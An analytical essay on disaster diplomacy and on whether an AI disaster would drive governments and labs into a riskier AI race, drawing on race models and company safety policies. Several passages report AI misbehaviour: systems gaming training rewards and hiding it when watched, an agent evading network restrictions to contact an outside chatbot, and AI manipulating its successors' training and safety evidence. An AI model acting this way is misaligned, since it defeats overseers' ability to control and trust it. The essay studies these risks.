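Ilan Kelman of University College London, the best-known scholar of disaster diplomacy, has found that a disaster can speed up a reconciliation that is already under way but doesn't create a new one. In *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, published by E-International Relations, he says that any such effect lasts for weeks or months. Over the following years, a change of leader, an old grievance or distrust matters more. According to his website, Disaster Diplomacy, the response to a disaster sometimes makes a conflict worse.

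Disaster diplomacy works by giving leaders who already want peace an excuse to pursue it. It often fails because leaders care more about other things. Ethiopia and Eritrea, at war from 1998 to 2000, would not link drought relief to ending the fighting. Accepting help from an enemy can also be humiliating. Cuba refused American aid during a drought in 1998, and the United States turned down offers from Cuba, Venezuela and Iran after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Cooperation sometimes works better when it is less visible. American and Cuban weather scientists worked together for years under Fidel Castro, most likely because their governments didn't know about it.

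### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey nearly fought over two uninhabited Aegean islets in 1996. In August 1999 an earthquake in north-western Turkey killed more than 15,000 people, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, and Greece was one of the first countries to send rescuers. Three weeks later a smaller earthquake hit Athens, and Turkey sent rescuers. In December Greece stopped opposing Turkey's candidacy for European Union membership.

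However, Greece and Turkey had begun talks before either earthquake. The war in Kosovo that spring had given their foreign ministers a common problem, and by early summer officials from both countries were discussing tourism, trade and the environment. *Greek-Turkish rapprochement* (Ker-Lindsay, 2000) argues that this earlier diplomacy was the basis of the improvement in relations.

The earthquakes probably helped by changing what voters would accept. Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) argue in *Avalanches and Olive Branches* that public compassion creates audience costs (lost support at home) for leaders who want to stay hostile, rather than for those who back down.

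Public enthusiasm also carried risks. Kelman said in Diplomatic Courier's *A friend in need temporarily* that people began demanding quick results, and that when none came, opponents could ask why the two governments were talking at all.

In October 2020, an earthquake struck the Aegean after months of naval confrontation between Greece and Turkey. The two leaders exchanged messages of solidarity, but *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, argued that a repeat of the 1999 rapprochement was unlikely, and the maritime disputes continued. Relations improved after earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey in February 2023, and the two countries signed a declaration on friendly relations that December. Turkey was also trying to repair its relations with the West at the time, so it is hard to say how much the earthquakes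 contributed.

### Kashmir and Bam

On 8 October 2005 an earthquake in and around Kashmir killed more than 70,000 people, nearly all on the Pakistani side. India and Pakistan had been in formal peace talks since 2004, and in April 2005 they had started a bus service across the line that divides Kashmir. According to Kelman, this was a good opportunity for reconciliation.

The disaster did little to reconcile India and Pakistan. Pakistan badly needed helicopters but would accept Indian ones only without their crews, and India refused those terms. The two governments did agree to open five crossing points. During the negotiations, bombs in Delhi killed more than 60 people, and India suspected militants based in Pakistan. Violence in Kashmir continued, and the talks made little progress on the territorial dispute.

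Akcinaroglu and colleagues compared this rivalry with the Greek–Turkish one, using time-series data and analysis of published texts. They concluded that routine violence had discouraged public support for cooperation between India and Pakistan. This is plausible, but comparing two rivalries can't separate the effect of violence from the effects of their other differences. For example, Greece and Turkey were NATO allies, and Turkey wanted Greece's vote for its EU candidacy.

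The United States and Iran had even less to build on. After an earthquake destroyed much of the Iranian city of Bam in December 2003, the United States delivered aid on military planes and temporarily eased some sanctions. Iran accepted the aid but declined a proposed visit by a senior American delegation. Kelman and the geographer JC Gaillard wrote in The Korea Times (2012) that earthquakes in Iran had offered chances to improve relations with the United States, but that relations had never improved as a result.

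### Aceh and Sri Lanka

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 hit two regions with long separatist wars, Aceh in Indonesia and the north and east of Sri Lanka. The Indonesian government and the Acehnese rebels signed a peace agreement on 15 August 2005 that has lasted. Kelman points out that the two sides had started negotiating on 24 December, two days before the tsunami. Several earlier attempts had failed, so nobody can know whether these talks would have succeeded without the disaster.

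In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers agreed a ceasefire in 2002. After the tsunami, they quarrelled over who would control the foreign aid. They agreed to share it in June 2005, but the supreme court suspended important parts of the deal weeks later. In November, voters elected a president who favoured a military solution. E-International Relations' *Climate Related Natural Disasters and the Onset of Civil Conflict* reports that deaths from the war rose from 14 in 2002 to more than 4,000 in 2006. The army defeated the Tigers in 2009.

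Both countries had some sort of peace process before the tsunami, but the Indonesian negotiators were just starting, while the Sri Lankan talks had been stalled since 2003. This might explain why the outcomes differed. Kelman also mentions politicians who gained power from the war, and a fear that working with the Tigers on relief would make them look like a legitimate government.

These cases expose a weakness in Kelman's theory. He counts trade links, cultural connections and secret negotiations as a basis for diplomacy, and most pairs of enemies have at least one of these. If peace follows a disaster, a historian can nearly always find an earlier contact to credit, and if it doesn't, the historian can always blame distrust. In a stricter test, researchers would rate each relationship using only what people knew before the disaster, then check whether the ratings predicted what happened.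 Kelman says that many archives remain unexplored and that a future disaster could overturn his conclusion.

### What the statistics show

Larger studies avoid the bias of choosing famous cases, but most of them are about civil wars. Brancati (2007), in *Political Aftershocks*, argues that earthquakes increase conflict because people compete for scarce food, housing and aid. She finds a larger effect when strong earthquakes hit crowded areas of poor countries that already have conflicts. Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, also find more conflict after disasters, specifically in low- and middle-income countries with slow growth, considerable inequality and governments that mix democracy with autocracy.

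*Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict* (Slettebak, 2012) instead links storms, floods and droughts to a lower risk of civil conflict. Slettebak suggested two reasons to Science Norway (*Natural disasters ease conflicts*): disasters create a feeling of community among the victims, and fighting in the chaos afterwards may be too burdensome. The second reason gives little hope of reconciliation, because people who stop fighting out of exhaustion can start again once they recover.

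A more recent study, by Caso, Hilhorst and colleagues, in *Does disaster contribute to armed conflict?*, finds no clear effect in either direction.

| Study | Disasters | Coverage | Effect on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brancati | Earthquakes | 185 countries, 1975–2002 | More conflict within countries |
| Nel and Righarts | Many types, including epidemics | 187 political units, 1950–2000 | Higher risk of violent civil conflict |
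| Slettebak | Storms, floods, droughts and similar | Worldwide, from 1950 | Lower risk of civil war |
| Caso and colleagues | All natural hazards | 163 countries, 1990–2017 | No statistically significant effect |

The type of disaster may explain part of the disagreement. An earthquake destroys houses and roads in a minute, whereas a drought develops over months and gives a government time to bring in food. But this explanation is incomplete because Nel and Righarts find that sudden climate-related disasters also raise the risk of civil conflict, and these overlap with the storms and floods in Slettebak's data.

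The estimated effect also depends heavily on what researchers control for. Caso and colleagues first found that a country was 40% more likely to have an armed conflict in a year with a disaster. When they controlled for other facts about each country, the estimate fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and nearly all of that drop came from adding population. Huge countries have more earthquakes and floods than small ones, and also more wars, so disasters and wars go together even if neither causes the other. Still, the usual margin of error around 0.14 runs from about −0.25 to 0.53, which includes the original estimate, so the study doesn't show that disasters have no effect.

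Canavan and Ide, in *Contention, cooperation, and context*, reviewed the peer-reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2022. They report that 55% found more conflict after disasters and 23% found less, leaving 22% that found no effect. The evidence for an increase was strongest for low-intensity conflicts. The 55% figure is not the probability that a disaster will cause conflict, because the count weights weak and strong studies equally and striking results may be published more often than null ones. The review also found support for disaster diplomacy as one way disasters reduce conflict.

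The most relevant statistics for the United States and China are about pairs of rival states. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, studied such pairs from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time until their next militarised dispute. They think that leaders who have handled a disaster badly adopt a more aggressive foreign policy to distract the public. The effect was most common in pairs with serious internal strife and several rivals at once. Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so the finding is only weak evidence about war between great powers. Still, the study covers more rivalries than the two that Akcinaroglu and colleagues examined, and its finding points in the opposite direction.

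Disasters can also change who is stronger. Tobias Ide's *Rise or Recede?* examines 21 armed conflicts in which a major climate-related disaster struck. Fighting escalated in 29% of them, declined in 33% and stayed the same in 38%. It tended to escalate when the disaster weakened one side and the other could take advantage, and to decline when neither side could. Bas and McLean's *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that even the expectation of future disasters can make conflict between states more likely.

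### COVID-19, the United States and China

COVID-19 is the closest the United States and China have come to a shared disaster that is supposed to reconcile rivals. It killed more than a million Americans and, by many outside estimates, more than a million people in China.

The US and Chinese governments were polite to each other early in the COVID-19 outbreak. On 24 January 2020, nine days after they signed a trade deal, President Trump publicly thanked China for its efforts and transparency. In February the State Department helped deliver nearly 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China. Then the virus spread in the United States. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus".

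Official contact shrank as well. China expelled more than a dozen American journalists in March, after Washington had limited the number of Chinese state media staff in the United States. Trump and Xi promised on the phone that month to fight the virus together, but there is no record of another call between them during Trump's first term. In July each government closed one of the other's consulates. By October relations were bad enough to prompt the first of General Milley's reassuring calls.

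Opinion surveys show the same decline but make the pandemic's share of it less clear. The Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2018, 60% in 2019, 66% in March 2020 and 73% that summer. The share therefore rose 13 points between 2019 and the summer of 2020, the same as in the year before, during the trade war. The pandemic may have kept the trend going when it would otherwise have levelled off, or given people a new reason for a view they were already coming to. China's new security law for Hong Kong and the American election, both in 2020, may also have contributed. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that urban Chinese respondents' rating of the United States also fell, by about a point on a ten-point scale, between mid-2019 and May 2020.

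The two countries had cooperated much better after SARS, a related disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. They expanded their joint work on infectious diseases, and American health officials worked alongside Chinese colleagues in Beijing. But Reuters reported that by early 2020 the main American public health agency had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in around three years. The comparison fits Kelman's view, since relations were improving after SARS and deteriorating before COVID-19. But it is imperfect because SARS killed nobody in the United States, so American leaders had no deaths to blame on China.

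The argument over the origin of COVID-19 did lasting damage to relations with China, even though few people in government believed that China had attacked anyone. In 2021 American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident, but they agreed that it was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak began. Americans were angry about carelessness and concealment, and this was enough to prevent cooperation. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and within weeks China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. Beijing said the tariffs were an ordinary trade measure, but many Australians saw them as punishment for the request.

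Elsewhere, the pandemic did little for peace. The UN secretary-general appealed for a global ceasefire, and more than 170 states had endorsed it by June 2020. But *When Covid‐19 meets conflict* describes research suggesting that conflict rose during the pandemic, though it cautions that a link to the pandemic is difficult to establish. Governments took five months after Chernobyl to agree on early warning, but members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part.

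Still, the pandemic did not lead to a war, and the trade deal formally remained in force. So a disaster that kills on this scale can badly damage relations between great powers for years without causing them to fight.

### When somebody built the disaster

Nobody causes an earthquake, so Greek rescuers could dig people out of ruins in Turkey without either government having to discuss who was to blame. But the system behind an AI disaster would have a developer, and the developer would have a home country. If an American system crippled Chinese hospitals, the Chinese public would more likely be angry than grateful for American help. The mechanism that Akcinaroglu and colleagues describe could then work in reverse, with leaders losing political support if they cooperated.

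Leaders would also have a stronger motive to divert blame than they do after an earthquake. Few voters blame a president for the earthquake itself, although they may complain about slow relief. After an AI disaster, they could ask why the government had let a company release the system, and pointing to a foreign culprit would be a convenient response.

Help would also be more intrusive. Engineers who removed an escaped agent from another country's hospital networks would learn how those networks were built and where they were weak. China might reasonably ask for American software and instructions but no American staff, as Pakistan wanted Indian helicopters without their crews. Washington might refuse because the software would reveal too much about the model. Such a deadlock would be less likely if the two sides had agreed in advance on neutral technicians, or on a tool that both had already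 inspected.

Reconciliation after an AI disaster would also be harder because an army might be able to use the system that caused it against an enemy, which is impossible with an earthquake. If the disaster wrecked one country's data centres and spared the other's, the stronger side might try to extend its lead, as armed groups did in some of the conflicts Ide studied.

An AI disaster would, however, give rival governments more to negotiate about than an earthquake does. They can't prevent earthquakes by treaty, but they could agree to test AI systems before release, report escapes or switch off a dangerous model. The country responsible could also apologise, pay compensation and punish the company. General goodwill is less likely than after an earthquake because someone is to blame, so a narrow safety agreement looks much more plausible than a reconciliation.

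Some AI disasters would give the United States and China less reason to blame each other than COVID-19 did. If an AI agent of unknown origin harmed both countries at once, neither would have an obvious culprit to accuse, much as after an earthquake. If an American system harmed only Americans, China could offer help without admitting fault, though American officials might suspect its motives.

Washington and Beijing have the kind of basis that Kelman thinks necessary. They trade heavily, have begun a dialogue on AI, and have agreed to create an incident channel. These links are thin, but they may be enough, since the Aceh negotiations were only two days old when the tsunami struck. They are no guarantee, though, because India and Pakistan did not reconcile after the Kashmir earthquake despite more than a year of earlier talks. If the effect of a disaster lasts only weeks or months, the two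 governments would also need a draft agreement ready beforehand, because the Greek and Turkish experience suggests that the public would soon lose patience with diplomats starting from nothing.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the analysis of rival states using only accidents that people caused. Caso and colleagues studied natural hazards, so they left out the industrial fires and nuclear accidents that their database also records. A new study could compare accidents that harmed only one country with those that spread to its rival. Few accidents would have spread this way, but they would be much closer to an AI disaster than a flood is.

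## Would AI built in a crisis be more dangerous?

If an AI disaster led to war or a faster arms race, the main danger to humanity's long-term future would come from the AI that people built during that crisis. A frightened government may want a more powerful system within months, which would leave developers less time to check whether the system will do what people intend. The added risk depends on how much faster a developer can work by skimping on safety and how badly it wants to beat its rival.

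### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this problem as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a catastrophe with probability $1 - s$.

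Each team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't mind which team wins. If $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader wins with safety $s$, the follower can expect a value of $s(1 - e)$. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, and its expected value would then also be just below $s - \Delta$. It therefore accepts defeat when

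$$s(1 - e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is the smaller of 1 and $\Delta / e$. This matches the result in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.4 and do better than the 0.36 it could expect from losing. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 80%.

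| Enmity | Chance of catastrophe with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of catastrophe with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

An AI disaster could raise or lower enmity, $e$, which is the ratio of what a team loses if its rival succeeds to what it loses in a catastrophe. Suppose a government counts a rival's success as a loss of 40 and a catastrophe as a loss of 100, so $e$ is 0.4. If it blames the rival for a massacre, it may come to count the rival's success as a loss of 100 too, and $e$ rises to 1. If instead an AI system escapes and the government concludes that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought, $e$ falls to 0.2, and a leader with the same lead can choose total safety. The model therefore gives reason to worry about disasters that make people angrier at a rival than afraid of the technology, but not to expect every disaster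 to make later AI more dangerous.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The model also assumes that the teams agree on how dangerous their choices are and can't make a deal or change their minds. Leaders who underestimated the danger would cut more corners than the model predicts.

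### Luck, secrecy and the chance to respond

Real races involve luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model so that a better score only improves a team's chance of winning. If the two scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first team wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1) + \exp(m k_2)}$$

The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives about a 52% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, but more than 99% when $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and $\Delta / e$, as in the original model. When $m$ is low, cutting corners on safety gains little, so both sides stay careful.

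The early nuclear race illustrates the difference. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and they spent far more on it. An AI disaster could have a similar effect if it showed that a particular method produces a very powerful system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a mutual pause more stable.

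Later models also weaken the idea that a large lead makes a race safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. A model in which the loser's precautions matter probably fits AI better than the original assumption, since a laboratory in second place could also lose control of a system. They report that *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, found that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

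Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the original model's surprising result that a race can be more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In that model, with two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare open capabilities with the more realistic case where each state knows only its own. They find that openness is usually safer, because a state that sees it is far behind may stop competing. Openness is more dangerous when a tiny advantage decides the race, because two states that see they are nearly level will both cut corners.

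In the original model and the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, but "pacing" is, in which the leader sometimes stops to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

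On this account, even two selfish governments could slow down if a disaster convinced both that the danger was high. But pacing is harder for impatient competitors, such as a government that expects war next month. It is also harder when firms can hide new systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes how firms that monitor each other badly can end up in a war of attrition. Each would stop if the other did, but keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

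There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

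These findings are only weak evidence for the worry about racing. Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns in an exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides.

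### From haste to misalignment

Rushed development can produce a misaligned system. If a system has found a shortcut to its training reward, testers have to notice the shortcut, developers have to change the training, and testers then have to check that the system hasn't just learned to hide the behaviour. Each round takes time, and a developer under pressure may skip the later ones, which are the most likely to reveal a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched.

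Companies were shortening their tests even without a war. In his chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage writes that their reports on new models typically describe outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes some of the change to more mature testing and some to competition. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity and let a test continue, so a company can miss a warning even without military pressure.

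A crisis would also bring more secrecy, which would shut out critics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) requires outside review when a public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. The reviewers get a fuller version and publish their comments, but Anthropic may withhold anything the law forbids it to share. A government could therefore prevent much of this review by classifying the work, without Anthropic breaking its promise.

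In a crisis, armed forces might start using an AI system before anyone knew how it could fail. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race already encourages the military to accept AI on weaker evidence than it would demand for other critical equipment. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. They are sceptical of claims about existential risk, and mainly fear unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit. Their argument shows that a person can expect rushed military AI to be dangerous without believing that it will seek power.

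Pressure for speed also encourages people to hand decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear retaliation, and suggest that something similar might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Delegating AI research itself may matter more for existential risk. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems used widely inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors, and even the evidence about whether those successors are safe. With plenty of time, a developer could have people check the most important results, but a developer racing through a war might have nobody to spare, and a fault in one system could then pass into the next.

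Finally, a crisis would cut researchers off from foreign colleagues who might spot a fault or already have a fix. In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two of the company's models. When scientists stop publishing, they can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

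### Pauses that depend on competitors

The leading AI companies did sometimes pause work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

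These pauses show that companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. But both companies paused in peacetime, when they had embarrassing incidents to explain. If a president believed that a Chinese system had just killed thousands of Americans, he might think a two-week pause would help the enemy. He could press the companies to resume, and their employees might agree with him.

Anthropic's written policy already makes its commitment to delay development depend on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This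 commitment lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are well protected and its own precautions are weaker.

The company's reasoning resembles the race model. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The worry is reasonable, but it leaves the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when the model gives the highest chance of catastrophe.

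Wartime secrecy would weaken the promise further. If both governments were hiding their projects, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence about a rival's progress or strong evidence about its safety measures, so neither promise to delay would apply. The policy would still allow Anthropic to pause by choice, as it did in August, but nobody could hold it to a commitment.

### The Manhattan Project

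The American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War is the obvious historical test, because it was a secret crash programme under a government that feared losing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this practically impossible, and further calculations supported his conclusion. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could study the question further, and he and some colleagues remained worried until after the first test, in July 1945.

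This is good evidence that people in a race will examine a danger that could kill them too. But the physicists' problem was unusually easy to check, because they understood the relevant physics well enough to compare the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. AI developers have no equivalent calculation for whether a system will turn against them. The people who checked the danger also belonged to the project, and the public, whose lives were at stake, knew nothing about it.

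Experts like these later made a serious mistake. In March 1954, during the race with the Soviet Union for hydrogen bombs, the American test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected six. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. A similar error in the calculation about the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

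Secrecy caused more ordinary dangers inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know that uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, noticed that they were storing uranium unsafely. The army at first resisted explaining the physics to the staff, but Los Alamos insisted that it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they understood the danger.

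Two Los Alamos scientists died in accidents with the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto it during an experiment, setting off a burst of radiation. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep apart two halves of a metal shell around the core when the screwdriver slipped. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them remotely. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the pressure of the race to build the bomb can't fully explain them. Dangerous habits from the war may have outlasted the emergency, but scientists can also be careless without a war.

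The Manhattan Project also continued after its original reason had disappeared. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds when he learned this. After an AI disaster, a crash programme started in response to a supposed attack might likewise continue even if investigators later cleared the country blamed for it.

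### Why a crisis might make AI safer

A government project might be safer than several competing companies. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined state from stealing their technology, and a thief might use it more recklessly. A government could protect a single site with soldiers and counterintelligence. Merging the companies would also reduce the number of competitors. In the original race model, when teams know each other's capabilities, those capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the average chance of catastrophe from 83% to 67%.

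The benefit could easily disappear if enmity rose at the same time. Five teams with enmity of 0.5 also face an average risk of about 67%, so replacing them with two bitter rivals would not reduce the risk. Government projects can also fail to keep their secrets. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design.

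A war might instead slow AI down if it reached Taiwan, though not every war that followed an AI disaster would. Taiwan makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and fighting there could stop most of the supply. Existing data centres would keep working, but companies would struggle to expand them or replace worn-out chips, which might give safety researchers several extra years. However, armed forces would probably take many of the remaining chips, and developers might use the rest for training rather than testing. If the shortage hurt the United States more than China, it would also shrink the American lead, and in the original model a smaller lead means less safety.

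Some people also doubt that slower development helps much, an argument that *Against racing to AGI* sets out before rejecting the case for a race. Researchers may need more capable systems to study how such systems go wrong, and those systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research. This is a serious objection to a simple pause but a weaker defence of a crisis programme, because better systems help safety research only if researchers get the time and computing power to study them before someone builds the next one.

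Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House, argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. A quicker transition would shorten that period. AGI could then help leaders simulate a crisis, foresee how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and avoid misunderstandings.

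But Kreps assumes that governments can roughly observe their rivals' progress, for example from published tests and the size of their computing projects. After a disaster, governments would be more likely to hide both. She acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret. Her argument is also mainly about war between states. A shorter period of uncertainty would not make a misaligned system safe, and leaders who relied on its advice in a crisis could be worse off than leaders who had no such system. Her case for speed is therefore much stronger when competition is open and fairly calm than when it begins with mass deaths.

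### What would settle the question

The most important unknown is how much safety a developer gives up by going faster. Researchers could measure this on a small scale by giving many engineering teams the same model to train, with the same hidden flaw in its scoring, and randomly assigning each team a deadline of two weeks or eight. Auditors who didn't know the deadlines would then look for faults. If the systems built in two weeks were almost as reliable as those built in eight, the central assumption of the race models would look doubtful. The results would apply less to advanced systems that can recognise a test, since small models may be unable to hide their faults.

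A better laboratory race would give both players a shared risk of losing everything and introduce an accident halfway through. Some players would learn that their opponent had caused it, and others that the technology had failed by itself. If the first group cut corners and the second slowed down, that would support the idea that blame matters more than the size of the shock. Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions failed, so researchers have good reason to register this prediction in advance and test it on new participants.

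Companies could provide evidence from real development by publishing, for each new model, how long outsiders tested it, which known faults remained at release, and whether competition had shortened any test. Anthropic could also say when it believes it has a significant lead and when it no longer does. Outsiders could then see whether its precautions change as the lead shrinks, although in a war this information would probably be among the first a government classified.
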